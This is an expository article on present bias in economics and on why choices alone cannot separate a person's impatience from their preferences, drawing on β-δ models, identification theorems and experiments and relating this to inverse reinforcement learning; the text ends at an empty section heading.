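# Separating Present Bias from Preference: What Economists Learned and What It Means for Inferring Human Values from Behavior

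## Present bias and the problem of reading preferences from choices

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits relative to all later ones. It leads people to plan one thing and do another. For example, someone resolves on Friday to start a diet on Monday, but on Monday would rather start next week. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, trace the idea back at least to the ancient Greeks, though it became established in economics only after David Laibson's 1994 doctoral dissertation.

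Present bias is a problem for the usual way of learning what people value, which is to watch what they choose. A shopper who takes tea when coffee costs the same presumably likes tea better. That inference assumes the shopper picks what they value most. But a choice depends on how a person decides as well as on what they want, and an observer who ignores this will mistake the effects of a bias for preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model built on the assumption that smokers do what they most value could predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

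### From constant discounting to the β-δ model

For most of the twentieth century economists described impatience with a single number. Let u_t stand for how good or bad period t is for a person, on a numerical scale that economists call utility. Under exponential discounting, the person at time t ranks plans by the total

U_t = u_t + δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + ...

where δ, the long-run discount factor, is a number at or a little below 1. Each further period of delay shrinks value by the same proportion, whether the delay runs from today to tomorrow or from day 100 to day 101.

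Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that a person who is free to reconsider a plan will generally not stick to it, even if nothing unexpected happens in the meantime. Whether they do depends on why they give a future date the weight they do. Someone who cares about drinking champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday gives that date the same weight as it approaches, whereas a weight based on how far off the date is changes every day. Strotz proved that when weights depend on distance, people will keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, which is exponential discounting. Under a constant rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as it is in 1957, so the person who reaches 1957 confirms the earlier decision. Strotz supposed that most people start life with a discount schedule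 that overvalues the near future, and that upbringing teaches many of them to act as if their rate were constant.

The formula that economists now use came from a different subject. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, wrote it down to describe how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of its descendants. In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to the conflict within a single person over time:

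U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + ...)

The only addition is β, the present-bias factor, which multiplies everything after the present. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β is below 1, everything in the future loses the same extra fraction of its value, on top of the ordinary discounting by δ.

Laibson called this pattern "quasi-hyperbolic" because it imitates a curve that psychologists had fitted to the behavior of animals and later of people. In the simplest hyperbolic version, a reward at delay x gets the weight 1/(1 + kx), with k a constant, so that impatience is steep at first and flattens gradually. Evans and colleagues show what follows with k set to 1 and delays counted in days. The person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is only 55. Yet they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and when the thirtieth day arrives they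 change their mind and take the $100. (The dollars here stand in for enjoyment. All these models discount utility, and someone who can borrow and save has no need to enjoy money on the day it arrives.)

The curves Laibson plotted in 1997 show how the three kinds of discounting differ. The table gives the weight given to a benefit at various delays for an exponential curve with δ = 0.97, a generalized hyperbolic curve, and a quasi-hyperbolic curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99.

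| Delay in periods | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The quasi-hyperbolic weights fall by 41 percent over the first period and by 1 percent over each period after that. An exponential curve falls by the same percentage every period, so it cannot fit both declines. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the problem with a person who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Compounded daily at a constant rate, that small difference leaves the same day next year with a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026. The person would then care about today roughly forty times as much as about that day, which nobody does. Any impatience that is noticeable over a few days therefore counts against the exponential model.

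This evidence favors neither the hyperbola nor the β-δ curve as clearly over the other. Economists adopted the β-δ form largely because it is easy to work with, and O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that few studies compare the functional forms directly. They still think β-δ also describes the psychology better, since nearly all of the departure from constant discounting seems to concern the immediate present. When experiments that delay every payoff find behavior close to exponential, the result supports β-δ over the hyperbola, because the bias in β-δ vanishes once no payoff is immediate.

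*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) introduced the term "present-biased preferences" as a plainer name for what the older literature called hyperbolic discounting. Its example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked on February 1, virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours, but when April 1 comes, most people are apt to put the work off.

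### The exercise example

A lecture by Laibson (2014), in *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, gives the example of an exercise session that takes 6 units of effort and discomfort at the time and brings 8 units of health benefit later. Laibson set β to one half, but here β is 0.6 and δ is 1, so the length of the delay does not affect the benefit's value.

The day before, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so β applies to both. The person values going at 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2 and wants to go. On the day itself, the cost is immediate, so β applies only to the benefit. Going is now worth 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2, and the person stays at home. They have learned nothing new in between and like exercise as much as before.

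The switch could not happen with exponential discounting, because the value of the session is always −6 + 8δ multiplied by some power of δ, and distance can shrink that value but not change its sign. With β in the formula, the person will switch whenever the cost lies between β times the benefit and the full benefit, which Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, write as b > c > βb. In this example, that is any cost between 4.8 and 8. If the cost is below 4.8, the person plans to go and does, and if it is above 8, they never plan to go.

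A person's long-run preference is the ranking they hold when all the consequences lie in the future. In the example, it favors exercise by 8 to 6 whatever the value of β, because β multiplies both sides. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat this ranking as the best measure of a person's welfare. Ericson and Laibson keep the name "present bias" for the β-δ model but call its wider family of models "present-focused", because calling the behavior a bias prejudges it as a mistake.

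Present-biased people often do only part of what they planned. In a lecture, Laibson (2018) considered effort e with an immediate cost of e²/2 and a later benefit of e. Beforehand, the person wants to maximize e − e²/2 and plans an effort of 1. In the moment, they maximize βe − e²/2 and choose an effort of β. If β is 0.6, they do 60 percent of what they planned.

Whether present bias makes people do too much or too little of something depends on the timing of its pleasant and unpleasant effects. Exercise is unpleasant at first and beneficial later, so people do less of it than they earlier wanted to. Candy is the reverse. Suppose it gives 2 units of pleasure when eaten and 3 units of harm later. When planning for tomorrow, the person with β = 0.6 decides not to eat it, since 0.6 × (2 − 3) is negative. With the candy in front of them, they eat it, since 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2. An observer who assumes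 that people do what they value will therefore underrate how much people value things they find hard to start and overrate how much they value things they find hard to resist.

### What people expect of themselves

A present-biased person's behavior also depends on whether they foresee their bias. Economists write β̂ for perceived present bias, the β that a person expects their future selves to have. A sophisticated person predicts it correctly, so β̂ = β. A naive person expects no future bias, so β̂ = 1, and believes that tomorrow's self will carry out today's plan. A partially naive person knows about the bias but underestimates it, so β̂ is between β and 1. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) modeled this intermediate case when most models of procrastination assumed that people were unaware of their bias.

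In the exercise example, naive, partially naive and sophisticated people all stay at home on the day, but the evening before they differ in whether they expect to go. In Laibson's lecture, the naive person joins the gym and never goes, while the sophisticated person neither joins nor goes. A partially naive person expects to go if β̂, their estimate of their own β, is above 0.75, because β̂ × 8 then exceeds 6. Someone with a true β of 0.6 who thinks it is 0.8 will therefore pay for the membership, and someone with the same β who thinks it is 0.7 will not, although both overestimate it.

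Expectations can also change what a person finally does, sometimes drastically. Another example in Laibson's lecture, adapted from O'Donoghue and Rabin, is a job that must be done within ten periods and takes 1.5 to the power t units of effort in period t. Suppose a naive person and a sophisticated person find the work equally unpleasant and both have a β of one half. The naive person compares doing the job now with doing it next period. Next period it will take 1.5 times as much effort, but they count future effort at half, so waiting seems to save a quarter. The comparison is the same every period, so they do the job at the deadline, when it takes about 58 units. The sophisticated person reasons backward from the deadline. They know they would wait in period 9, so waiting in period 8 would mean doing the job in period 10, when it takes 2.25 times as much effort. Half of that is still more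 than the effort of doing it in period 8, so they would act then and, by the same logic, in periods 6, 4 and 2. They therefore do the job in period 2, when it takes 2.25 units.

O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in 1999 that foresight can make matters worse when the reward comes first, as with candy, because a person who expects to give in later sees less point in holding out now. Foresight can also lead people to take detours that look odd from outside. Evans and colleagues describe two walkers who both prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route, which passes the donut shop, and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who does not consider temptation has no good explanation for Beth's route.

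### Why the day's choice cannot settle the matter

Now suppose a second person has no present bias but gets less out of exercise, valuing its later benefit at 4.8 instead of 8. On the day, the net value of exercising for this person is 4.8 − 6 = −1.2, so they stay home. The net value for the biased person was also 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2, so nobody could tell the two apart from their behavior that day.

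Watching for longer does not separate β from the benefit. Imagine that the cost of a session varies with the weather and the observer keeps records for years. Both people go whenever the cost is below 4.8 and stay at home whenever it is above. The observer can estimate β times the benefit as precisely as they like, but cannot learn either number alone. This is a failure of identification. A quantity is point identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it to one value. Here the product is point identified at 4.8, but the benefit is not identified at all without outside evidence. If other evidence showed that β lies between 0.5 and 1, the benefit would have to lie between 4.8 and 9.6, and economists would call it partially identified. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice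 Models*.

Asked the day before, the biased person says yes to exercise and the person who values it at 4.8 says no. Recording plans as well as actions would therefore tell these two people apart, but people also break plans for reasons other than present bias. Ericson and Laibson mention a twisted ankle, which makes exercise a bad idea for anyone. Economists call a change in what a person wants at the moment of choice a taste shock when the observer does not see it. A third person with no bias, who values exercise at 8 and expects it to cost 6, plans to go but stays at home when a twisted ankle raises the cost to 9.

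| Person | Benefit | Cost on the day | β | Value of going, seen in advance | Value of going, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 8 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Unbiased, low benefit | 4.8 | 6 | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Unbiased, taste shock | 8 | 9 (expected 6) | 1 | 2 | −1 |

An observer who sees only the day's choice cannot tell these people apart. If the observer also knows what each person had planned, they can identify the one who gets little from exercise, but they still cannot distinguish present bias from a bad ankle.

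Observers should not assume present bias when the evidence is unclear. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did as much as anyone to promote the model, warned in 2015 that present bias predicts nothing until one specifies what people like, when they decide and what constrains them. They think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from differences in taste, price and peer pressure in youth than from differences in β. An observer who assumes everyone is present-biased will misread the person in the table's middle row, dividing 4.8 by a β of 0.6 that the person doesn't have and getting 8.

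### Reward functions and machines that infer them

Computer scientists face the same problem. A reward function is a numerical description of what counts as good, which a learning system tries to maximize. One for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most things people care about are harder to specify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system instead observes sequences of actions and searches for a reward function that would make those actions sensible.

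The method works at scale. In what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of overall route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists have their own version, dynamic discrete choice, and the survey shows that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics. Both fields also assume that the people they observe are maximizing their rewards. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the requirement that people be approximately optimal "a big limitation". They study people who are still learning a task, but the limitation applies equally to people with a present bias.

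Both fields do allow for some inconsistency. A common rule makes people more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. The randomness represents error or, in economists' interpretation, taste shocks. Random error can't account for present bias, which consistently pushes choices in one direction. In the standard version of the rule, the probability of going to the gym is 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the value of going on the day. An unbiased person who values exercise at 8 has v = 2 and goes on 88 percent of days. The biased person has v = −1.2 and goes on 23 percent. However much noise is assumed, an unbiased person with a benefit of 8 would go on more than half of days, because v is positive. A system that assumes no bias therefore fits the 23 percent by setting the benefit at 4.8 instead of 8.

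When the user asks whether to book an exercise session for next Thursday, the system compares a benefit of 4.8 with a cost of 6 and recommends against it. But the user, thinking about next Thursday, values the session at 8 against a cost of 6 and would have liked to go. More data of the same kind will only make the system more confident in its estimate of 4.8. If the system instead assumes a β of 0.6, it will give this user good advice, but it will also keep recommending exercise to a user who really does get only 4.8 out of it.

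The observer's conclusions about preferences therefore depend heavily on the behavioral model, the assumed rule that turns preferences into actions, and the observer cannot test that model with the day's choices. The observer needs something more, which might be a choice the person made in advance, a forecast of their own behavior, the price they would pay to restrict their own later choices, or an assumption about which circumstances affect the future but not today's costs. Economists have tried all of these on human subjects. The remaining questions are which of them can tell a bias from a preference, under what assumptions, and whether an AI system that mostly sees what its users did could obtain the same evidence.

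## What choices alone cannot reveal

In the exercise example, someone with a β of 0.6 who values a session at 8 behaves on the day exactly like an unbiased person who values it at 4.8. Economists have found that, without further assumptions, richer records of choices do not help at all to separate present bias from preference. This includes records of the long sequences found in real life, where today's choice changes tomorrow's situation, even though they hold more information than a count of gym visits.

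### Every β fits some set of utilities

John Rust stated in 1994 that choices alone do not determine utilities in dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly what an observer must assume to determine the utilities: the discount factor, the probability distribution of the taste shocks, and the utility of one reference option, both now and later. Under those assumptions, only one set of utilities for the other options fits the data, but an observer who assumes a different discount factor will find a different set that fits equally well. Magnac and Thesmar cite an extreme case that Charles Manski proved in 1993, in which a model of someone who ignores the future always fits the choices of someone who looks ahead.

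The people in these results had no present bias. Abbring and colleagues extended the result to sophisticated people with any β and δ. They assume the observer knows the exact choice frequencies in every situation, the distribution of the taste shocks, and how each action changes what the person faces next. The observer also sets the utility of one option to zero, the usual normalization. The proof works backward from the last period, and a small example shows how.

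Suppose a person decides on each of three evenings whether to practice the piano. If they practice tonight, they will be in form tomorrow, and if they skip, they will be rusty. Skipping has a utility of 0 and δ is 1. As in the gym example, the person practices with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the value of practicing compared with skipping. The observer can therefore calculate v from how often the person practices. It is 2 for someone who practices 88 percent of the time and 0 for someone who practices half the time.

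On the last evening there is no future to consider, so v is just the utility of practicing that evening. The observer sees the person practice 88 percent of the time when in form and 50 percent when rusty, and concludes that the utilities are 2 and 0.

Those utilities determine the value of being in form on the last evening. The person sees that evening's taste shocks before choosing the better option, so their average utility is ln(1 + e^u), where u is the utility of practicing. This average is 2.127 for someone in form and 0.693 for someone rusty, so being in form is worth 1.43.

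On the second evening, v is the utility of practicing that evening plus β times 1.43. A rusty person who practices half the time has a v of 0, so the utility of practicing when rusty must be −1.43β. Each value the observer assumes for β therefore gives exactly one utility, such as −1.43 if β is 1 or −0.86 if β is 0.6. The observer can then calculate the value of arriving at the second evening in form and use it to solve for the first evening's utilities in the same way.

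| Evening | Condition | How often the person practices | Utility of practicing if β = 1 | Utility of practicing if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | In form | 88% | 2 | 2 |
| Third | Rusty | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | In form | 73% | −0.43 | 0.14 |
| Second | Rusty | 50% | −1.43 | −0.86 |
| First | Rusty | 50% | −0.62 | −0.45 |

Both columns of utilities reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, and so would a column for any other β. There are as many unknown utilities as frequencies, so no data are left to determine β or δ. Observing more evenings doesn't help, because each new frequency adds another unknown utility. Abbring and colleagues prove the same result for choices with no last period.

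The two columns imply different things about what the person wants. The day before a second evening when they are rusty, the person would weigh the full later benefit of 1.43 against the unpleasantness of practicing. If β is 1, practicing is worth −1.43 + 1.43 = 0, so they would like to practice on half of such evenings, which is what they do. If β is 0.6, practicing is worth −0.86 + 1.43 = 0.57, so they would like to practice on 64 percent of them.

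The columns also predict different behavior in new circumstances. If practice stopped carrying over to the next evening, the unbiased person would practice on 19 percent of such evenings and the biased one on 30 percent. The observer also cannot use the choices to check the normalization. Rawat and Rust point out that a model with the wrong value for the reference option still fits behavior perfectly, even though its estimated rewards are wrong and its predictions about changed circumstances may be wrong too.

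The utilities in the table may seem implausible, because practicing when rusty has a utility of −1.43 on the second evening and 0 on the third for no apparent reason. An observer who assumed that it feels the same every evening could reject both columns. The theorem depends on letting utilities vary freely from one period to the next, so economists who want to estimate β have to restrict them. Some use an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects future payoffs but not today's. A simpler approach is to assume that the activity is equally pleasant in every period, apart from random variation.

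### Tasks with a deadline

In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) made this simpler assumption and asked whether it was enough. In their model, a person has a single task to do before a deadline, such as paying a parking ticket or writing a referee report. Each day they learn how burdensome or pleasant the task would be that day, and either do it or wait. Missing the deadline brings a penalty. The daily payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, which the person knows. The observer doesn't know the distribution, but does know the exact completion rate for every day, meaning the chance that someone who has not yet done the task does it that day.

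The single distribution is essential. If it could change from day to day, the observer could explain any record with any β. The observer would only have to suppose that the disutility of the task is either 0 or 1, and that the chance of a 0 on each day equals that day's completion rate.

In records of this kind, delay can reflect either present bias or a sound reason to wait. The β-δ model predicts that naive people will put off unpleasant tasks, and Heidhues and Strack mention earlier research that classified people as procrastinators if they chose a health plan close to the deadline. But an unbiased person also has a reason to wait, because tomorrow may be a better day for the task. Economists call the value of keeping that possibility open the option value of waiting.

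Suppose the effort a task takes on any day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and an unbiased person with a δ of 1 must do it by day 5. Waiting until day 5 means an average effort of 5, so on day 4 they act only if the effort is below 5, which happens half the time. Seen from day 3, waiting leads half the time to doing the task on day 4 with an average effort of 2.5, and otherwise to doing it on day 5 with an average effort of 5. These average 3.75, so they act on day 3 only if the effort is below that. Working back to day 1 in the same way, the share of people who do the task each day, among those who haven't yet done it, is 26, 30, 38, 50 and 100 percent. About one in six people do the task on the last day, even though none of them has present bias.

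Present bias changes how much a person minds waiting, but the calculation has the same structure. Let v_t be the value of waiting on day t, which is negative when the task is unpleasant. For a sophisticated person,

v_t = βδ × A_{t+1} + δ × W_{t+1} × v_{t+1}

where A_{t+1} is the chance of doing the task the next day multiplied by the average payoff when they do, and W_{t+1} is the chance of waiting again. The second term has no β of its own because v_{t+1} already includes it. A naive person uses the same reasoning but works out the two chances as if tomorrow's self had no bias. On the last day, v_t is the discounted penalty.

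People do the task when the day's payoff is greater than v_t. Heidhues and Strack proved that v_t never rises as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β, δ and β̂, so completion rates never fall.

For unpleasant tasks, the reason is easiest to see by comparing the last day with the day before. Someone who waits on the last day gets the penalty. Someone who waits on the day before may get the same penalty, but a day further away, or may do the task on the last day, which they will do only if it is less bad than the penalty. Waiting is therefore at least as attractive on the earlier day, and the same comparison applies to every pair of days before that. With pleasant tasks, such as taking a day off, a biased person's later selves tend to act too soon. If a later self still prefers to wait, the earlier self, who is more patient about that choice, will want that too, so an extra day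 can only help.

So nobody in this model wants an earlier deadline, not even a sophisticated person who knows they will procrastinate. But some students in experiments impose earlier deadlines on themselves. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, an earlier version of the paper, Heidhues and Strack (2019) concluded that such students either do not have β-δ preferences or expect some days to be systematically worse for the task than others.

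A falling completion rate would be evidence against the whole model, whatever the value of β. Even this test works only for one person or for a group of identical people. If some members of a group always act on the first of three days and the rest always act on the last, the group's completion rate drops to zero on the second day, although no individual's rate ever falls.

### Why any rising pattern fits any β

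Since every β produces rising completion rates, the rise itself is no evidence of bias. Heidhues and Strack's main result is that the exact shape of the rise is no evidence either. Suppose completion rates never fall and stay strictly between 0 and 100 percent. If the person is sophisticated, then for any β and δ, some distribution of daily payoffs produces exactly those rates. The same holds for a fully naive person if δ is below 1 and there is a penalty for missing the deadline.

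A shortened version of the last example shows how this can happen. If the unbiased person has three days instead of five, their completion rates are 37.5, 50 and 100 percent. A person with a β of 0.6 has the same rates if the task costs them 1 on 37.5 percent of days, 3 on 12.5 percent and 10 on the remaining half. The average cost is 5.75, so on day 2 waiting feels like a cost of 0.6 × 5.75 = 3.45. They do the task if it costs 1 or 3, which happens half the time. On day 1 the expected cost of waiting is 3.625, which feels like 2.175, so they do it only if it costs 1, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. In this example the rates are the same whether the person is naive or sophisticated.

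| | Unbiased person | Person with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cost | Anything from 0 to 10, equally likely | 1 (37.5% of days), 3 (12.5%) or 10 (50%) |
| Highest cost they accept on day 1 | 3.75 | 2.175 |
| Highest cost they accept on day 2 | 5 | 3.45 |
| Completion rates | 37.5%, 50%, 100% | 37.5%, 50%, 100% |

The biased person is less willing to do the task at any given level of difficulty, but easy days are common enough to make up for it. An observer who sees only when people finish cannot know how many easy days they had.

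The general proof for sophisticated people uses a similar construction. Heidhues and Strack place possible payoffs exactly at the values of waiting on successive days and make the probability of each one equal to the rise in the completion rate from one day to the next. (In the example, the days that cost 3 account for the rise from 37.5 to 50 percent.) This leaves a set of linear equations, which they show always has a suitable solution. For naive people, they guess the value of waiting on each day, build a distribution that gives the right completion rates for that guess, and then calculate the values of waiting that the distribution would produce. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that for some guess, the calculated values match the guessed ones. Heidhues and Strack's theorem does not cover partially naive people because neither method works for them, though β seems unlikely to be easier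 to learn when observers must also work out how much of their bias people foresee.

This failure is stronger than partial identification because completion rates rule out no value of β, even when the observer knows δ and the penalty. Knowing the mean and variance of the payoffs does not help much either. If the observer does not know the penalty, or the task is compulsory, an unbiased and perfectly patient person could always have produced the same record, with payoffs of any mean and variance. This is because adding the same amount to every payoff and the penalty, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change such a person's decisions.

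Heidhues and Strack note that present bias may still be a major reason people finish things at the last minute. Their theorem shows only that completion times cannot establish that it is.

### Two examples with standard assumptions

Economists who estimate β from completion times usually avoid the theorem by assuming the payoffs follow a standard distribution. Heidhues and Strack give two examples of how this can go wrong.

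In the first, the observer even assumes the right kind of distribution. A person has thirty days to pay a parking fine and gets a payoff of −5 if they fail to do so. The nuisance of paying varies from day to day according to a log-normal distribution, so it is small on most days and very large on a few. One person has no present bias and a median daily nuisance of about 2.7. The other is sophisticated, with a β of 0.8 and a median nuisance of about 1.6 that varies more. Their completion rates are within half a percentage point of each other on each of the thirty days, and both are about 73 percent on the last day. Distinguishing these two people would take a lot of data even if the observer knew they were the only two possibilities.

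In the second example, the observer is wrong only about the shape of the payoff distribution. An unbiased person has five days to do a task whose payoffs follow a uniform distribution, meaning that all values within a range are equally likely. The observer knows the exact completion rates, the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and that δ is 1. When the observer instead assumes each of four other common distributions, the estimates of β range from about 0.56 to 0.82, although the true value is 1.

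Observing more people would not help, because it would only make the completion rates more precise, and the observer already knows those exactly. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Online Appendix for Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, repeated the exercise with longer deadlines to see what observing more days would do. The table gives the estimates for an observer who assumes the person is naive. They change by about 0.03 at most if the observer instead assumes the person is sophisticated.

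| Shape the observer assumes | Estimated β, 5 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The choice rule in the gym and piano examples, which economists and computer scientists use routinely, comes from the logistic distribution. In the logistic row, an unbiased person looks as if they discount everything after today by about a quarter.

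The estimates in the table improve with more days, but they are still well below 1 after sixty. In another version of the example, the person is naive with a true β of 0.9. The four wrong shapes give estimates between 0.47 and 0.73 from five days of data, and the estimates eventually move further from 0.9 as the deadline lengthens toward sixty days. An observer can also overestimate β. When an unbiased person's payoffs follow a logistic distribution, an observer who assumes an extreme value distribution estimates β at 1.19, which would mean that the person gives extra weight to the future.

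In the five-day example, poor fit would not alert a researcher to the wrong assumption, because the wrong model with normally distributed payoffs and a β of 0.82 fits almost as well as the true one. Its average log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, is −1.59187 per person, against −1.59186 for the true model. An observer would need records of roughly 100,000 people before the evidence favored the true model by even a factor of three. If the observer also has to estimate the mean and standard deviation, a model of a naive person with a β of 0.81 and extreme value payoffs matches the true model's average log-likelihood to all five decimal places.

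A good fit does not show that the estimate of β is right here, because a change in the payoff distribution can offset a change in β. If the observer assumes a particular family of distributions, the best-fitting β is whichever value best makes up for the difference between that family and the true distribution. The estimate can look precise and still reflect little more than the choice of family.

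### Asking what people would pay to be rid of the task

Heidhues and Strack also consider an observer who could learn, at the end of each day, how much the person would pay to continue with the task or, if it is a chore, to be rid of it. For a tax return, this is the price they would pay to have someone else file it immediately with no hassle. The observer can then learn the value of waiting, v_t, from that price instead of inferring it from an assumed distribution.

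These prices help because the two reasons for delay affect them differently. If someone is waiting for a better day, the task must be much easier on some days than on others. Each passing day removes one chance of an easy day, so the value of waiting should fall quickly as the deadline approaches. A present-biased person will put off an unpleasant task even when there is little to gain from a better day, and the value of waiting falls more slowly for them.

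In the three-day example, with one unit of cost equal to one dollar, the unbiased person would pay $3.75 at the end of day 1 to be rid of the task and $5 at the end of day 2. The person with a β of 0.6 would pay about $2.18 and $3.45. These prices distinguish the two people but do not determine β, because sophisticated people with any β above about 0.62 could, given suitable costs, produce the same completion rates and prices as the unbiased person.

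Heidhues and Strack derived a set of inequalities that identify exactly which values of β and δ fit a given record of completion rates and prices. The inequalities apply to sophisticated people, but Heidhues and Strack explain how to extend the method to partially naive people by computer. The method also assumes that a person's enjoyment of money is separate from the unpleasantness of the task, that each additional dollar is worth the same as the last, and that a dollar is worth the same on every day of the study. The second assumption is reasonable for small sums, and the observer can relax it by doing more computation. No one has to choose between money today and money later, so borrowing and saving do not distort the results.

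The inequalities need a lot of data to be useful. Heidhues and Strack applied them to the unbiased person with uniform payoffs, assuming the observer knows every completion rate and price exactly. With five days of data and δ known to be 1, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 fits. Twenty days of data narrow the range to values close to the true β, but only if the observer knows δ from another source. If δ is unknown, a β of 0.84 still fits after twenty days.

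## Experiments that compare plans with later choices

Experimenters cannot separate present bias from preference using only a record of what people did, so many also record what people planned. They ask each person to choose among options that all lie in the future, and when the day comes they offer the same options again. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, call this a revision design. Experimenters usually tell people that one of the two choices, picked at random, will take effect, which gives them a reason to take both seriously.

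In the exercise example, a person with a β of 0.6 wanted to go when asked the day before but stayed home on the day. Researchers use revision designs to look for the same pattern in a group. The plan should show the long-run preference, since β doesn't affect the choice when every consequence is in the future. People without present bias also change their minds when they turn out to be hungrier or busier than they expected, but such surprises presumably push about as many people one way as the other. If most of the changes favor immediate pleasure or avoid immediate effort, present bias seems to be the explanation.

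The design does not depend on people knowing about their bias, because a naive person and a sophisticated one with the same β give the same two answers. Economists and psychologists have used it to study food, work, entertainment, debt repayment and opioid use.

### Snacks and groceries

The best-known example is Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* (1998). Participants chose a snack to receive a week later, either something healthy, such as fruit, or junk food. When the week was up, the experimenters unexpectedly let them change their minds. Averaged over all conditions, 49 percent chose a healthy snack in advance and 17 percent chose one on the day, according to figures that Strack and Taubinsky quote. Far more participants switched to junk food than to fruit.

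Read and van Leeuwen, who were mainly interested in hunger, varied how hungry people were and found that appetite at the time of planning affected what people chose for the following week. A plan can therefore reflect a passing state like hunger as well as a long-run preference.

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, used the design outside the laboratory. They ran two home grocery delivery programs in food deserts, areas where fresh food is hard to buy. An early draft describes a three-week program in which over 200 grocery store customers selected foods for delivery and could later change their selections. The researchers found substantial differences between what people chose in advance and what they chose when they were about to receive the food.

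### Unpleasant work

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger measured β using tedious work in *Working Over Time* (2013, published in a journal in 2015). They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment. In one job, participants copied lines of blurry, meaningless Greek text by clicking on letters, and in the other they completed rows in the video game Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute at first.

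In week 1, participants divided the tasks for each job between week 2 and week 3. In week 2 they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers, and this time the week 2 tasks were due that day. They made each division at five exchange rates between early and late tasks. Their responses to these rates show how quickly the work became more unpleasant as the number of tasks increased, which the experimenters needed to estimate β.

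Everyone who completed the experiment received $100 in week 7, so how they divided the work did not affect their pay. Each week they had to do ten tasks of each job before making any choices. This meant that nobody could avoid logging in by moving all the work to the other week, and that everyone had just been reminded what the work was like.

The analysis covers 80 of the 90 people who finished. It excludes one person whose choices were lost to a computer error and nine whose choices did not change with the exchange rates in at least one week. On average, the 80 people planned to do 26.59 tasks on the earlier date, but when that date arrived they chose to do 24.12.

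To turn this difference into an estimate of β, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that doing e tasks on top of the ten compulsory ones costs (e + 10)^γ, where γ is above 1 because each additional task is more unpleasant than the last. On the day, a person with a δ of 1 who faces an even exchange rate chooses e₁ tasks now and e₂ next week to minimize

(e₁ + 10)^γ + β(e₂ + 10)^γ

The best division satisfies ((e₁ + 10)/(e₂ + 10))^(γ−1) = β. The estimates were about 1.59 for γ and 0.888 for β (standard error 0.033). With these values, someone who had planned to do 25 tasks each week would do 21 or 22 in the first week and leave the rest for the second. When Augenblick and colleagues added data from weeks 4 to 6, when participants repeated the exercise, the estimate of β rose to 0.927.

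Selecting one choice at random may have hidden some of the bias. Each participant made twenty choices in the first two weeks and only one took effect, so the consequences of any one choice were immediate but unlikely. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once just before the work. Present bias was far greater in a choice whose consequence was certain as well as immediate.

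### Why payments can mislead

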